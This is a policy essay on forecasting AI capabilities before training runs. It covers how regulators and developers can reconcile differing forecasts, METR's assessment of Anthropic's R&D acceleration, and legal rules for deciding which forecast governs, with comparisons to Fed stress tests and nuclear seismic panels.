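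A forecasting method that worked well on past models can fail when training methods change. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used AI judges to compare how models solved problems, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics and science, the paper's method failed to beat a simple average in four of the ten half-year periods tested. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their own forecasts might also be too low, because nearly all their data predated reasoning models.

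A forecast that was accurate on the day of the test can also be wrong a year later, because better tools and methods can improve the same model's results. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, while the best public set-up for the same model reached 62.2%. A backtest should therefore record two results for each old model, one from its release and one with the best methods available a year later. Comparing them shows how much improvement a forecast should allow for in case someone steals the weights and keeps using them as methods improve.

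Saturated tests, on which the best models solve almost everything, hide both progress and forecasting errors. If Models R and A had each completed 39 of the 40 intrusion tasks, the forecaster could not measure growth between them, and predicting a high score for Model B would take no skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a partial remedy from the research group Epoch AI, which puts easy and hard tests on a single scale so that a trend can continue after models saturate one test. Another partial remedy is to compare how models solved the easy problems, which cut the squared error to about a fifth of the error from using scores alone, but this requires a model that has already been trained.

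Finally, AI may speed up the research behind the next model. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that this has begun, but most published backtests come from years of slower progress. Suppose time horizons had been doubling every eight months, and the pace doubled just as the forecaster made a one-year forecast. The actual time horizon would be 2.8 times the predicted one, an error one and a half times as large as the forecaster assumed. Measuring algorithmic efficiency again shortly before the forecast would reduce this problem, but it cannot reveal a method that AI agents discover afterward.

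### When to widen the range or withdraw the method

The numbers in this checklist are suggestions. If the range is correct and contains the result two times in three, four or fewer of ten results would fall inside it about 6% of the time, and three in a row would fall above it about 0.4% of the time. A forecaster who withdraws a method in February won't have time to build another, so they should use a simple trend with a wide range and state that no tested method supports the number.

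| What the forecaster finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Four or fewer of the last ten results fell inside the two-in-three range | Widen the range to match the actual misses |
| The plan goes further beyond the data than any backtest did | Widen the range, separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| The developer will use a kind of training that no backtested model had | Widen the range upwards and ask for trial runs with the new method |
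| Identical trial runs gain the skill at very different points | Add that variation to the range |
| Later tools greatly improved an old model's result | Give separate forecasts for release and for a year later |
| AI has sped up the developer's research since the last backtest | Widen the range upwards and rely less on trends over time |
| Three results in a row came in above the range | Withdraw the method |
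| A simple trend line had a better Brier score on the same models | Withdraw the method |
| Later information leaked into the backtest | Withdraw the method until it passes a clean one |
| The reference model solves nearly every task | Withdraw the forecast until testers have harder tasks |

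## Finding out why two forecasts differ

The regulator gives Model B a 31% chance of crossing the 160-hour threshold, and the developer gives it 14%. (Earlier examples used 8% for a developer that assumed plain prompting.) The September test will not show which side reasoned better, because a model that stays below the threshold fits both forecasts, so the two sides need to find out why they disagree before training starts.

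### Comparing the forecasts one input at a time

Each side first seals its forecast in a file containing the exact question, the probability, the central estimate, the uncertainty, the code, and every input with its source. Each side sends the other a hash of its file, and they exchange the files on the same day, say 15 February. Otherwise, a developer that saw the government's 31% first could pick an input that brought its own figure below whatever level triggers extra duties.

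They then check that both files answer the same question, with the same plan, tasks, pass mark, elicitation and deadline. Two forecasters can use the same ordinary phrase to mean very different things. For example, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from AI, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what the figure could mean. One possible meaning is that AI helped as much as if employees did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. If the questions differ, both sides recalculate their forecasts for an agreed question and keep the sealed originals on record.

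Next, the regulator replaces one of its own figures with the developer's, recalculates, restores its own figure and moves on to the next.

| Item | Regulator | Developer | Regulator's result with the developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, relative to Model R | 6 | 6 | 31% |
| Algorithmic efficiency, relative to Model R | 3 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Model R's time horizon | 20 hours | 20 hours | 31% |
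| Method: growth per tenfold effective compute | 4 | 4 | 31% |
| Elicitation adjustment | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| Standard deviation, in log₁₀ hours | 0.30 | 0.30 | 31% |

Only the efficiency figure changes the result. With the developer's 1.5, Model B has 6 × 1.5 = 9 times Model R's effective compute, and

time horizon = 20 × 9^0.602 ≈ 75 hours

P = 1 − Φ((log₁₀ 160 − log₁₀ 75) ÷ 0.30) ≈ 14%

Putting the regulator's 3 into the developer's calculation turns 14% back into 31%, so this one input explains the whole gap.

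When two inputs differ, the order in which they are swapped affects how much of the gap each seems to explain. Suppose the developer had also used Whitfill and colleagues' slower growth rate, which would have lowered its forecast to 6%. If the regulator swaps efficiency first, the forecast falls from 31% to 14%, so efficiency seems to account for 17 points of the 25-point gap. If it swaps the growth rate first, efficiency seems to account for only 7 points (13% to 6%). The fair way to divide the gap is to average the results from both orders, which attributes about 12 points to efficiency and 13 to growth.

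Swapping single inputs doesn't work if the two sides use different methods, for example if the developer extrapolates from loss and the regulator from time horizons. In that case, each side can run its method on the other's data. If the forecast changes with the data, the two sides disagree about the facts. If it changes with the method, their backtests are the best guide to which forecast to believe.

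### Honest differences, errors, hidden facts and convenient estimates

The swaps locate the disagreement but don't explain it. A developer could arrive at 1.5 in at least four ways.

| Explanation | How it could produce the 1.5 | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest difference in evidence | The developer expects the gain in small trials to shrink at full scale | It uses 1.5 in its own planning and can name a result that would change its mind |
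| Error | It measured the gain against Model A instead of Model R | Someone repeats the calculation from the raw logs |
| Undisclosed fact | It has a larger trial run that went badly, or plans to drop one of the new methods | The cluster's job list contains a run missing from the file |
| Self-serving estimate | It believes 3 but reports 1.5 to avoid extra duties | Its internal budget or talks with investors assume 3 |

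Correcting an error can push the forecasts further apart. If the 1.5 is really the gain over Model A, the developer's forecast should be 40%, as in the earlier check against that model, and the regulator's 31% is also too low.

Errors can be mundane. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

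Self-interest is the hardest explanation to prove, because a developer can always give a respectable reason for choosing the lower of two plausible figures. The developer's past forecasts can help. If its central estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, five models in a row will beat them only about 3% of the time. But the developer might have shared a mistake with everyone else, as forecasters of language models did in the 2022 tournament, so the regulator should check whether its own forecasts for those five models were too low by as much.

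An estimate can be convenient for the regulator too. Officials usually get more blame for missing a danger than for raising a false alarm, so their forecasts may drift upwards. The developer should be able to apply the same tests to the regulator's forecasts.

### The trial run that would settle the efficiency figure

The evidence already on file is mixed. Model A's 40-hour time horizon implies that its methods were about 2.6 times as efficient as Model R's. If so, the developer's estimate of 1.5 would mean that it plans to train Model B with less efficient methods than its predecessor's. But the six methods in the regulator's database lost part of their gain in full-sized runs, which supports the developer's estimate.

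Suppose the developer measured the threefold gain on models trained with 10²³ FLOP. The regulator assumes the gain will still be threefold in the full run, at 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer expects it to shrink by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 1.5 in the full run. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator therefore expects a gain of 3 and the developer expects about 2.2.

To test this, the developer trains one model with the new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP and two with Model R's methods, at 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new model's loss matches that of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, the regulator is right and the forecast should be 31%. If it matches that of the 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model, the forecast should be 14%. A gain of 2.6, roughly halfway between the two, would give about 22% if the trend continued. Both sides should write down which forecast each result would imply before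 the results arrive.

The three models would take about a day and a half on Model B's 200,000 chips and cost about $14 million, just over 1% of the cost of pretraining. If the chips are ready in mid-February, there is time to do this before 1 March.

Comparing time horizons instead would not work, because testers could not distinguish the roughly 2.7-hour tasks the new model would manage on the regulator's assumption from the 2.3-hour tasks it would manage on the developer's. Loss can be measured more precisely, but if the removable error falls with compute as in the first section's example, it will differ by only about 1.5% between the two comparison models. The developer should repeat some cheaper runs with different random starting values to check that chance alone doesn't produce gaps that large.

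Loss also covers only pretraining, but the disputed figure includes post-training. If the developer's doubts are about reinforcement learning, the trial must include a scaled-down version of the work planned for July and August.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

No developer and regulator have published a pair of forecasts like these. The closest real case is METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but METR has no legal powers, and it was checking Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own research.

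Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speed-up. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and involved about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. That is about 28 person-weeks, somewhat less than the 35 assumed for a forecast of Model B. According to a list quoted by Mowshowitz, METR saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.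 Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The main public evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

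One of METR's checks resembles an input swap. When METR included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' are.

Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this could be consistent with overall progress only doubling in speed. Part of a model's improvement comes from extra training compute, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally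 and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gets a figure below 50% by counting one more input, the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has good reason to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

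software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the logarithmic growth in this formula. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's result.

Part of this disagreement is about wording. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, one could reasonably attribute the resulting progress to either the compute or the AI. The rest is factual, and someone with access to Anthropic's records could find out how much its research compute grew and whether it would have grown anyway.

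### Where Anthropic's report was too low

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

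METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the review also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

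This was mainly a dispute about presentation, since 1.97 is less than 2. But if errors in either direction are equally likely, a central estimate of 1.97 leaves nearly an even chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to zero. Stating a probability instead of just "less than 2" would have made this uncertainty clear to readers.

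Anthropic had an interest in reporting a figure below its own threshold, but it gave METR the private figures that revealed the problem. The public evidence doesn't show whether the wording was self-serving or cautious.

A review that used only the public version would have missed the gap between the public and private versions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's other review of the August report, relied solely on the internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing from it. A reviewer who relies only on a company's internal report can find weak arguments and contradictions, but is unlikely to discover a fact that the company left out.

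### Redactions, and the threshold Anthropic declared met

In the wider assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but could not disclose what was redacted. The redacted material includes Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which are the part most relevant to a government forecaster.

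Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had to describe the risk to investors. According to Zinner, it warned in its first securities filing, on 26 October, that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 9 November, it wrote in a technical report that it did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, citing "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than the results of its existing models.

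| Statement | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Progress up to mid-July | Speed-up below 2 |
| METR's review, 5 November | The same period | Plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Progress up to October | About 2 |
| Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, 9 November | One model | Threshold not met, with some uncertainty |
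| Anthropic's filing, 10 November | Future models and the overall rate of progress | Threshold met |

The last two statements can both be true because they answer different questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated version of the threshold among its differences from the previous report, so anyone comparing the February and August verdicts would first have to check the threshold's wording. Cotra, who had seen only the redacted public version of the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

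### From a company's pace to one planned run

METR's finding would help with a forecast for Model B but could not replace one. Suppose Anthropic were the developer, and its speed-up applied equally to network intrusion. UK AISI's eight-month doubling time dates from before most of the acceleration. If progress were 1.4 times as fast, Model R's 20 hours would grow to 86 hours in a year, which gives an 18% chance of crossing the threshold. At 1.9 times, it would grow to 144 hours, which gives a 44% chance. Whether the speed-up is measured on Anthropic's models or on everyone's would therefore change the forecast more than the whole dispute over Model B's efficiency does.

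The case shows that a small outside team can learn enough in eleven weeks to correct a company's public account using the company's own figures. It also shows a developer making a formal safety decision because of what it expected from future models, which is the kind of decision a forecast before training is meant to inform. But METR had Anthropic's permission, and a regulator could not count on every company to give it.

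Nobody has tested how accurate either side's forecasts are. METR studied existing models and did not publish a probability for a planned one. Anthropic's expectation can't be scored because its filing did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. If METR had sealed its own forecast for the future model before reading Anthropic's, and both had later released their figures, the model's test results would have allowed the first comparison of their accuracy.

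## Deciding which forecast governs

The regulator and the developer may narrow the gap between their forecasts of 31% and 14% by comparing inputs, but Model B's pretraining is due to start on 1 March whether or not the gap narrows. A law that creates a second forecast should therefore specify in advance which forecast has legal effect. Otherwise, the two sides would have conflicting assessments and nothing would oblige anyone to act, which is the situation the Commons committee described.

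### When precautions are worth the cost

The choice of forecast matters only in relation to the trigger probability, which is the forecast chance of crossing the threshold above which extra duties apply before the run. Suppose the duties for Model B cost 20 units. They include stronger protection for the weights, closer monitoring and tighter limits on staff access. Suppose also that they would prevent a loss of 100 units if the model crosses the 160-hour threshold. If the chance of crossing is p, the precautions save 100p on average, so they are worth buying when

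100p > 20, or p > 20 ÷ 100 = 20%

At 31%, the expected loss without precautions is 31 units, so spending 20 makes sense. At 14%, the expected loss is only 14 units, so the precautions cost more than they save. The simple average of the two forecasts is about 22%, just enough to trigger the duties.

A small change in the assumptions reverses that last result. If the precautions would prevent only 80 of the 100 units, the trigger becomes 20 ÷ 80 = 25%, and the average falls below it. If the loss were 400 units and the precautions prevented all of it, the trigger would be 5%. Both forecasts would exceed that, so nobody would need to settle the dispute. How large a loss to assume is a political judgement, so ministers or legislators should set the trigger, rather than forecasters. Ministers or legislators may also want a lower trigger than the formula gives if a country could not recover from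 the loss.

With the 20% trigger, wrongly skipping the precautions is worse than wrongly taking them. If 31% is right and the developer takes no precautions, the expected loss is 11 units higher than it had to be. If 14% is right and the developer takes them, it is 6 units higher. An official with no idea which side is right should therefore order the precautions, and should drop them only if at least 65% confident in the developer's figure. With the 25% trigger, the two excess losses are swapped, so the official would need about 65% confidence in the regulator's figure to order the precautions.

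### Five rules applied to Model B

| Rule | Governing figure | Trigger of 20% | Trigger of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's forecast, unless unreasonable | 14% | No duties | No duties |
| Regulator's forecast | 31% | Duties | Duties |
| The higher forecast | 31% | Duties | Duties |
| Average of the two | About 22% | Duties | No duties |
| Panel | Its own figure | Duties if it gives the regulator's forecast over 35% of the weight | Duties if it gives that forecast over 65% |

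Letting the developer's forecast stand unless it is unreasonable causes the least delay and the fewest lawsuits, because the government rarely intervenes. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this rule. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. But it also assumes that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and this rule leaves those incentives unchecked. Model B's developer can point to six real methods that lost part of their gain at full scale, so a reviewer could hardly call its efficiency figure of 1.5 unreasonable. A company that knows this will choose the lowest figure it can defend, and the government will miss dangers that an even-handed estimate would have revealed. The EU's rebuttal procedure at least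 places the burden of proof on the company.

If the regulator's forecast governs, the developer gains nothing by lowering its own number, but it can gain by slanting the information it gives the regulator, who depends on it. This rule misses fewer dangers if the regulator is accurate or merely cautious, but it also raises more false alarms, and it causes delay whenever the regulator is late. American courts can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary. However, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That deference would help an agency that can explain its 31% much more than one that refuses to reveal its method.

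Using the higher forecast misses the fewest dangers, but it builds in a bias. If both sides are typically wrong by s doublings, and their errors have a correlation of r, the higher of the two central estimates will on average be too high by

s × √((1 − r) ÷ π) doublings

With s = 1 and r = 0.5, this comes to 0.4 doublings, or about a third. A government that wants a safety margin can get one more openly by lowering the trigger. The rule also discourages candour, because the developer's forecast can only raise the governing figure. The developer might as well file 1%, and the regulator would lose a useful second opinion. A company could also complain in court that the agency had given up its discretion, since the rule doesn't let it explain why the higher number is better.

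Averaging the forecasts takes no time and can improve accuracy if the two sides make different mistakes, but it is easy to manipulate. If the regulator forecasts 31%, the developer can bring the average below 20% by reporting anything under 9%. A regulator that expects this will be tempted to raise its own figure. Sealed filing makes both kinds of manipulation harder, though each side may still guess roughly what the other will file.

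"Average" is also ambiguous. If the forecasters average their central estimates, in doublings, instead of their probabilities, the result is about 92 hours and, with the uncertainty still at 0.30, a 21% chance of crossing. If they also narrow the uncertainty to reflect a correlation of 0.5, the chance falls to 18%, which is below the trigger. The law would therefore have to specify the formula. An agency defending an average in court would also have to defend a number that neither side believes or can give reasons for.

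A panel can examine the efficiency figure itself, so it is the best of the five options for resolving the actual disagreement. It is also the slowest, which is expensive if the chips stand idle while the experts deliberate. Panels often split the difference, which encourages both sides to exaggerate. Salary arbitration in American baseball addresses this by making arbitrators choose either the player's figure or the club's. An extreme figure is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. This rule would suit a dispute about one input, such as the one over Model B, better than a dispute about five inputs. A panel's written reasons would help in court, although in the United States the panel might have to advise an official instead of deciding, because the constitution limits who can exercise government power.

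### How the Federal Reserve uses its own forecast

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, applies the second rule to large banks. Every year it designs an imaginary recession, collects detailed data from the banks on their loans and trading positions, and runs the data through its own models to estimate each bank's losses, income and capital in that recession. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

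The result determines the bank's stress capital buffer. This is the capital it must hold on top of a legal minimum of 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

The buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9% in the test and plans dividends worth 0.8%, its buffer is 3.8%, and it has to hold at least 8.3%. The largest global banks must hold more. In the 2026 test, which covered 32 banks, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of nearly $708 billion and a fall in the banks' combined capital ratio from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%.

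The largest banks also have to run tests with their own models and publish a summary. Supervisors can compare the two sets of results, but only the Fed's enter the formula. A bank that disagrees with its buffer has 15 days to request reconsideration, and the Fed has 30 days to answer. Morgan Stanley made such a request in 2025, and the Fed lowered the bank's buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%. The Fed then included adjustments consistent with that decision in its methods for the 2026 test (Federal Reserve, 2026).

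The weakness of this procedure is that the Fed reconsiders its own work. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, complained in October 2025 of "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

### The dispute over secret models

For years the Federal Reserve published only partial descriptions of its stress-test models. In a 2019 notice, it acknowledged that more detail would make the tests more credible, but it had also heard warnings that banks could use the detail to reverse-engineer the models. A bank that knows which assets the models underestimate losses on can buy more of them and look safer than it is. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, lists this and "window dressing" among the objections of Michael Barr, a Fed governor.

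Banks disliked being subject to a calculation they could not check. In *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024), published on 23 December, the Federal Reserve Board promised more openness. Banking and business groups sued the next day. In October 2025 the Board proposed to publish its stress-test models and take public comment on them. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned that the stress test could become "an ossified exercise that will provide illusory comfort".

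Consultation slowed the process. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) decided to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of the comments. The June test used largely unchanged models and did not affect any bank's buffer. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented again, arguing that the frozen buffers were out of date.

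The Federal Reserve Board adopted the final stress test rules on 29 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr against (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed will seek comment on its scenarios and models every year and average its results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging starts in 2028, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, and the Fed expects the changes to roughly halve yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level. The Fed will be averaging two of its own results, so the rules offer no precedent for averaging a regulator's forecast with a company's.

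An AI regulator could avoid part of this dispute by publishing its method and keeping the test tasks secret. A developer that knows the formula could still exploit it, for example by moving compute into a kind of post-training that the formula undercounts. The regulator would therefore need a way to correct the method quickly, and could use a new version at once and take comments afterwards. If it instead froze its forecasts for a year, as the Fed froze the buffers, time horizons that doubled every eight months would be 2.8 times as long by the end of that year.

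Banks are easier to forecast than AI models in that the Fed has records of millions of loans, some from real recessions, whereas Model B's regulator has six comparable training methods. Mistakes about banks are also easier to repair. A bank with too little capital can usually raise more or stop paying dividends, but a developer can't retrieve stolen weights. AI forecasts are easier to check, however, because testers will measure Model B within months, while the Fed's hypothetical recession seldom happens.

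The Fed's formula also raises the buffer gradually above the floor as results worsen. Under a single trigger, forecasts of 19% and 21% can lead to opposite outcomes, which gives a company near the line a strong reason to shade its figures. Two or three levels of duty would weaken that incentive. Barr has suggested going further and separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). For AI, this would mean letting an official consider the forecast without having to follow it. Companies would then have less reason to manipulate the forecast, but they would have more to gain from lobbying the official.

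### Two estimates of the same earthquakes

In the 1980s, two groups estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the industry. In NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of reactor accidents, the NRC ran the same plant models with each group's estimates. The table gives the expected number of core-damaging earthquakes per million years of reactor operation.

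| Plant | Livermore, mean | EPRI, mean | Livermore, median | EPRI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, Virginia | 120 | 25 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | 77 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 |

At Peach Bottom, the mean based on Livermore's estimates was about 25 times the one based on EPRI's, and the medians differed by a factor of about six. At Surry, the means differed by a factor of about five and the medians by a factor of about two and a half.

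Much of the gap came from how the two groups consulted their experts. Livermore questioned specialists individually, and one of its five experts on ground shaking favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others did. That opinion raised the mean sharply but barely moved the median. EPRI used six teams that shared data and discussed it in workshops. Livermore also counted smaller earthquakes at first, down to magnitude 3.75, whereas EPRI started at magnitude 5.

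The same thing could happen on a panel for Model B. If five experts put the chance of crossing at 10%, 12%, 14%, 15% and 90%, the mean is 28% and the median is 14%. The duties would apply under the mean but not under the median. The fifth expert may have misread the question or may be the only one who understands the new training method, and no formula can determine which.

Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s, with more care over how they expressed uncertainty, and its new estimates came much closer to EPRI's. The NRC, the Energy Department and EPRI then jointly sponsored a seven-member committee, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, to work out how such studies should use experts. In 1997 the committee concluded that differences in procedure mattered more than differences in science.

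Its procedure separates proponents, who argue for a particular model, from evaluators, who have to weigh all the models, including those of rivals. The experts work from shared data, challenge one another in workshops and revise their judgements. A person or team called the integrator then builds a distribution that represents the range of views an informed specialist could hold, and takes responsibility for it. Reviewers follow the work as it happens so they can object while there is still time to change it. The committee described four levels of effort, from a small team that reviews the literature to a full panel with formal interviews. The three sponsors later used the procedure to build a joint model of earthquake sources for the region, which they published in 2012.

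This approach suits the dispute over Model B, in which both sides are currently proponents. An integrator would ask how much a typical efficiency gain shrinks at full scale and how much experts could reasonably disagree given the evidence.

The comparison fails on time and on incentives. The joint earthquake model took about four years, and Model B's forecasters have five weeks. Forecasting an earthquake doesn't affect the fault, but a developer can respond to a forecast by changing its plan, its trial runs or what it discloses. The earthquake experts could also share most of their data, whereas an AI panel would depend on secret files. The regulator could deal with the time problem by doing the slow work between training runs. Once a year, a standing panel could agree on answers to general questions, such as how much efficiency gains shrink, and case officers could then apply them within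 days.

### A provisional decision for Model B

Different rules among the five could apply at different stages of a case. The regulator's forecast could govern at first, but only for safeguards that it can later lift. A panel could then hear an appeal, and the regulator would need the panel's agreement for anything more drastic, such as blocking the run. This order makes sense because, with a 20% trigger, taking unnecessary precautions does less harm than omitting necessary ones.

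For Model B, reversible safeguards could include:

- storing checkpoints in the most secure part of the data centre
- requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights
- cutting the training and testing environment off from the internet
- keeping the model out of the company's own research until testers have examined it

The developer can remove most of the safeguards within a day or two, but canceling a chip contract would be expensive to reverse. Delaying the run until everyone agrees would also be expensive. At $10 million per unit, the safeguards cost $200 million, about as much as leaving the chips idle for three weeks. The run should therefore start on time with the safeguards in place.

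| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The two sides exchange forecasts |
| 22 February | Each side files its objections and names a result that would change its mind |
| 26 February | The regulator issues a provisional decision with reasons |
| 1 March | Pretraining starts under the safeguards |
| 13 March | Last day to appeal |
| 12 April | Last day for the panel to answer |
| 1 May | The developer saves a checkpoint for full tests |
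| 22 May | The regulator confirms, changes or lifts the safeguards |
| 1 September | The safeguards lapse unless the regulator renews them |

The written reasons should give both forecasts, identify the efficiency figure as the cause of the gap and explain why the regulator chose 3 over 1.5. They should also state which test result would end each safeguard. A company needs to know what would reverse a decision in order to plan around it or appeal against it.

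The appeal uses the Fed's limits of 15 and 30 days, but people who had no part in the forecast should hear it. They could overturn the decision if it relied on a wrong input, ignored evidence or required safeguards out of proportion to the risk. The safeguards should stay in force during the appeal, or a company could appeal to avoid them in the weeks when they matter most. If their total cost of 20 units is spread evenly from March to August, a developer that wins on 12 April will have spent a little under 5 units.

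The rules also need a default in case the regulator misses its deadline. *Certified Safe* describes a 1938 American law that gave the drug regulator only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, which Congress extended to 180 days in 1962 after a drug tragedy. Model B's regulator has only weeks. If it has not decided by 1 March, the run could start under a standard set of safeguards that applies to every frontier developer. These would lapse after, say, 30 days unless the regulator gave reasons for keeping them. The developer would not have to wait for a late decision, and the regulator could not keep restrictions in place indefinitely by delaying.

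### Updating both forecasts from a checkpoint

On 1 May, Model B will have used about 53% of its pretraining compute. If testers give that day's checkpoint full elicitation and a short version of the planned post-training, and the checkpoint already shows the whole efficiency gain, the regulator's method predicts a time horizon of about 78 hours and the developer's predicts about 51 hours.

Neither side should simply replace its forecast with the test result, because the test has its own error. Of the total uncertainty of 0.30 in base-10 logarithms, about 0.24 comes from Model R's measurement, the efficiency gain and the growth rate. For simplicity, assume that these three errors affect the checkpoint as much as the finished model. If the test result is typically off by a factor of 1.4, or 0.15, the share of the surprise that each side should carry over to its September forecast is

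k = 0.24² ÷ (0.24² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.72

For example, a result of 80 hours is 57% above the developer's prediction, a difference of 0.195 in base-10 logarithms. The developer therefore raises the logarithm of its September estimate by 0.72 × 0.195 = 0.14, which takes the estimate from 75 hours to 104. The test also reduces both sides' uncertainty from 0.30 to about 0.22.

| Result of the 1 May checkpoint | Regulator's new forecast | Developer's new forecast | Average |
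|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| 80 hours | 27% | 20% | 23% |
| 110 hours | 43% | 34% | 39% |

The two forecasts move closer together whatever the result, because both sides now share evidence. A result of 50 hours would justify lifting the safeguards whether the trigger is 20% or 25%. At 110 hours the safeguards would stay, and the regulator could ask the panel for stronger ones before post-training begins. The middle row is still a close call because the average exceeds the 20% trigger but not the 25% one, although the regulator's 27% exceeds both. The regulator's forecast falls from 31% to 27% even though the result is slightly higher than it predicted, because with less uncertainty a large overshoot is less likely.

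Both sides should file the updating formula in February, so that neither can explain away an unwelcome result in May. They may disagree about how accurate the test is. If its typical error were 0.28, the same as for METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, k would be only 0.42, and the forecasts would stay further apart.

The regulator can't repeat a full round of tests every few days. *Certified Safe* suggests running small tests very often, larger ones less often, and the full set at regular intervals. An unexpected jump in a small test's results could bring the next full round forward. Model B's safeguards also need the spare margin that the proposal requires, because the model's abilities can grow between when the developer saves a checkpoint and when its test results arrive.

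### When the regulator is wrong

If the regulator's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about seven in ten developers that pay for precautions because of a 31% forecast will end up with a model below the threshold. Each of them could then say that its precautions were unnecessary. Compensating them all would be like refunding insurance premiums after every year without a fire. It would also push the regulator towards low forecasts, because it would have to pay for its false alarms while other people suffered the harm from dangers it missed.

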